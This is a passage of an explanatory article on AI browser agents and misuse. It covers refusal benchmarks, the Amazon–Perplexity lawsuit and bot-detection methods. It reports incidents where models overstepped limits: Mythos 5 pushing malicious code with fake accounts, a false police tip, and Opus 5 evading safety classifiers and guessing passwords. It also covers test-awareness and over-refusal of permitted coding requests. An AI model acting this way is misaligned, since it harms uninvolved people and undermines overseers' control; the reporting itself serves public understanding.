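where *p* is the chance that it works, *v* is the gain if it does, and *c* is the cost of trying. Suppose one stolen password in 1,000 still opens an account, and each account is worth $40 to a thief. An attempt is then worth 4 cents on average. A worker who costs 10 cents per attempt loses the thief money, while an agent that costs 1 cent makes a profit. The prices are made up, but they show which sites have most to fear: those too awkward for a script and not valuable enough to justify a person's time.

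Agents don't remove every obstacle to misuse. Many sites require a working phone number to open an account, and an agent that can fill in the form still needs the number. Phishing has fewer such obstacles, since most of the work is researching each victim, writing to them and answering their replies.

Influence campaigns take the most sustained work, because someone has to run many false identities for weeks. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models could do this on simulated social media platforms. The model had to find phone numbers and email addresses for its accounts, read replies to its posts and deal with bans. The two scenarios were lowering turnout for a political candidate and inflaming divisions within a country. To measure ability separately from willingness, Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 5 with less safety training. At the hardest level, its median scores were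 23.5 and 26 out of 32. Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need a person to direct many of the steps. The fully trained version refused both tasks.

### Whether agents refuse

In October 2025, hCaptcha, which sells bot and fraud detection, tested five popular browser agents on 20 common kinds of abuse, including card testing, in which a thief finds out which stolen card numbers still work, and impersonating customer support. According to hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025), the agents "attempted nearly every malicious request". In its account on SecurityBrief, a technology news site, hCaptcha also listed resetting other people's passwords and said vendors had "no meaningful safeguards in place".

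hCaptcha benefits from that conclusion, because websites that can't rely on vendors to prevent abuse have more reason to buy detection. Attempting a task is also easier than completing it, and some of the requests could be innocent. A woman might ask an agent to reset her father's password because he asked her to. Still, agents that attempted nearly everything can't have been distinguishing innocent requests from abusive ones. The agent versions hCaptcha tested are now more than a year old.

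Anthropic found a related weakness in its own models a few months later. According to its February report, quoted in Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were unusually open to misuse in some computer-use settings, and in some cases had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

The July system card for Opus 5 reports results from 112 harmful tasks given to models that controlled a computer in a sandbox. The tasks covered surveillance and unauthorised data collection, making and spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Anthropic separately tested its coding agent on 61 requests it should refuse, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive requests it should carry out, such as checking a website for weaknesses.

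| Model tested by Anthropic | Harmful computer tasks refused | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | 89.00% | 99.82% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.70% | 89.42% | 99.82% |

On the computer tasks, Opus 5's rate is equivalent to refusing 105 of the 112, and Mythos 5's to refusing 96. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mainly in tasks that involved compiling information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. The rates are for the models without added safeguards, so a finished product might block more of the tasks. Anthropic designed the test and the table covers only its own models, so the results can't show whether Claude refuses more often than the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini. hCaptcha used different tasks,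 so its results can't be compared with these.

A model that refuses more can also be less useful. Sonnet 5 refused more malicious coding requests than the other models, but it also carried out the fewest permitted ones.

Someone planning abuse can also divide the job into parts that look harmless. Opus 5 sometimes detects this. When a tester asked it to draft tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of several fictional people, it declined because the tweets could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. But a novelist might want the same tweets, and the model may be unable to tell from the conversation which kind of user is asking.

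### What the vendor and the website can see

A vendor can look for misuse across all of a customer's tasks. One password reset is unremarkable, but 500 in a night for 500 different people is a clear warning. Vendors often have the information they need for this even when the agent works on the customer's computer. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives its next instructions from them. Perplexity could therefore look for suspicious patterns, though only by examining what customers do in their browsers. If a criminal runs a model with downloadable weights on their own machines, no vendor can notice the misuse.

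Some criminals may already be using commercial AI browsers. hCaptcha, a bot-detection company, says it has detected fraud and abuse campaigns in 2026 that are "likely using Perplexity Comet". The evidence would be stronger if Perplexity had traced the activity to a user account and closed it, because hCaptcha has to infer from a browser's behaviour what is operating it.

Websites have traditionally used CAPTCHAs to tell people from programs, for example by asking visitors to click every traffic light in a grid of blurry photographs. Browserbase's *The CAPTCHA arms race* traces the name to a 2003 paper. Many newer systems work without asking the visitor to do anything. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five of these, including Roundtable's own, and found significant differences in how well they detected bots and agents.

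Websites find it especially hard to detect an agent that works in the customer's own browser. If a customer asks an agent to reorder printer ink, the request for the shop's page comes from the customer's usual browser and home internet address, with the cookie from their last login. The agent reads the page after the browser has displayed it, so the shop's server has no record of that step. The shop can still study the timing and pattern of clicks and typing, but the agent's developer can make those look more human. A cloud browser is easier to recognise because its traffic comes from the vendor's machines.

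hCaptcha accuses some agent companies of evading detection in the same ways as criminals, and argues that legitimate agents should identify themselves. An agent could do this with a digital signature. Browserbase, which rents out hosted browsers, is adopting a system for this called Web Bot Auth. In a signature system, the agent's operator publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request it sends, and the website checks the signature with the published key. Anyone can write a company's name in a request, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature.

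The website could then let a known agent search for products but require the user to confirm any payment. It could also report abuse to the operator, which should be able to find the user responsible. But the signature only establishes who operates the agent, and the user may still intend fraud. A criminal can also run an agent that doesn't sign its requests. The website would have to treat unsigned traffic with suspicion, but in the printer-ink example that traffic looks just like an ordinary customer's. If an agent runs on users' computers, someone could also take the program apart and copy any secret key stored in it.

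### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon complained that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet shopped in customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, which broke Amazon's terms of service. The customers had asked it to shop for them. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On March 9, 2026, a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction, an order that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

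The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on August 4. Rijo explains that the ruling depended on the meaning of "accesses". The federal law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read this as referring to a person. Comet runs on the user's computer, and its browser requests pages from Amazon in the ordinary way. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The judges therefore decided that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is the user's tool. The California claim failed for the same reason.

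Perplexity compared the assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than a traditional browser, and pointed out that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between these comparisons, but they considered the public interest and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

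Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, and Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in the latest ruling, on September 10, the appeals court rejected the request and left the August decision in place.

The case continues in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint that Amazon filed on September 21. The complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

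The judges' reasoning in August suggests that a thief who sends an agent into someone else's account is the one accessing it, and so can't blame the software. That reasoning may not protect a vendor whose agent runs in a cloud browser, because the vendor's machines then contact the website. The judges didn't have to decide either question.

The day before it filed the new complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment details. Amazon evidently found some way to recognise Muse, so websites can sometimes detect an agent that doesn't identify itself.

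Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A shop with that concern might turn away a safe agent as soon as it identified itself, which gives honest developers a reason not to sign.

### The UK hacking test

Agents have also acted against real people when no user asked them to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

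On July 28, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system. It then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found that an agent had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of them. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these 10 runs, and AISI tested it in 43 runs in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

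In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer didn't accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm but was still serious.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation to study the cause. Mythos 5 often stated in its written reasoning that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A simple mistake about the setting therefore can't explain all the attacks. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos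 5.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. If they recognised the test, their good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

The exercise shows that an agent can use a fraudster's methods, including fake accounts, to pursue a goal that didn't require them. But the agents had been told to hack something and ran without safeguards that a customer would normally have, so the rate of nine runs in 43 doesn't indicate how often an agent would misbehave while booking a hotel.

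AISI has since strengthened its security, its sandboxes and its monitoring, and no longer enables internet access as standard in its hacking tests.

### Other tests that reached real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during its own security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported this alongside a recent OpenAI disclosure that also involved models reaching real systems during safety testing. The OpenAI disclosure and the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK exercise suggest that the problem isn't confined to Claude.

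Anthropic first reported three incidents and found a fourth in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

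These incidents differ from the UK one because the testers gave the model false information about its surroundings. A better model might still have detected that the systems were real, but the testers could have prevented the harm by disconnecting the machine.

### The false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases that it considers much less severe, though some are closer to everyday browsing. The report sorts them into four kinds: Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved the websites of federal, state and local government agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described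 the real-world impact as minimal.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders with a false tip, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was working through an automated test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

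Anthropic had told its Claude model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the tip had reached detectives, it could have wasted their time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

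The usual defences against hijacking might not have prevented this. The page contained no hostile text for a filter to find, and a check comparing the action with the task might well have allowed it, because filling in a form is a reasonable example of something to do on a web page. The list of banned actions failed because the same action can be harmless on a restaurant's site but serious on a police site. Requiring approval for every submission would have stopped the tip, but it would also have stopped an automated test whenever the model reached a form.

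Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and caught it occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. Anthropic says these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task. They made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is one output from the model, and an agent may need dozens to finish a task. If each task took 50 completions and each attempt occurred in a different task, a rate of 0.01% would affect one task in 200.

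After the summer's incidents, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before any software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like the false tip.

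Customers can't take the same precaution, because a browser agent needs the live web to do its job. Users of Claude in Chrome are responsible for its actions, so a user whose agent sent a false tip might have to explain it to the police.
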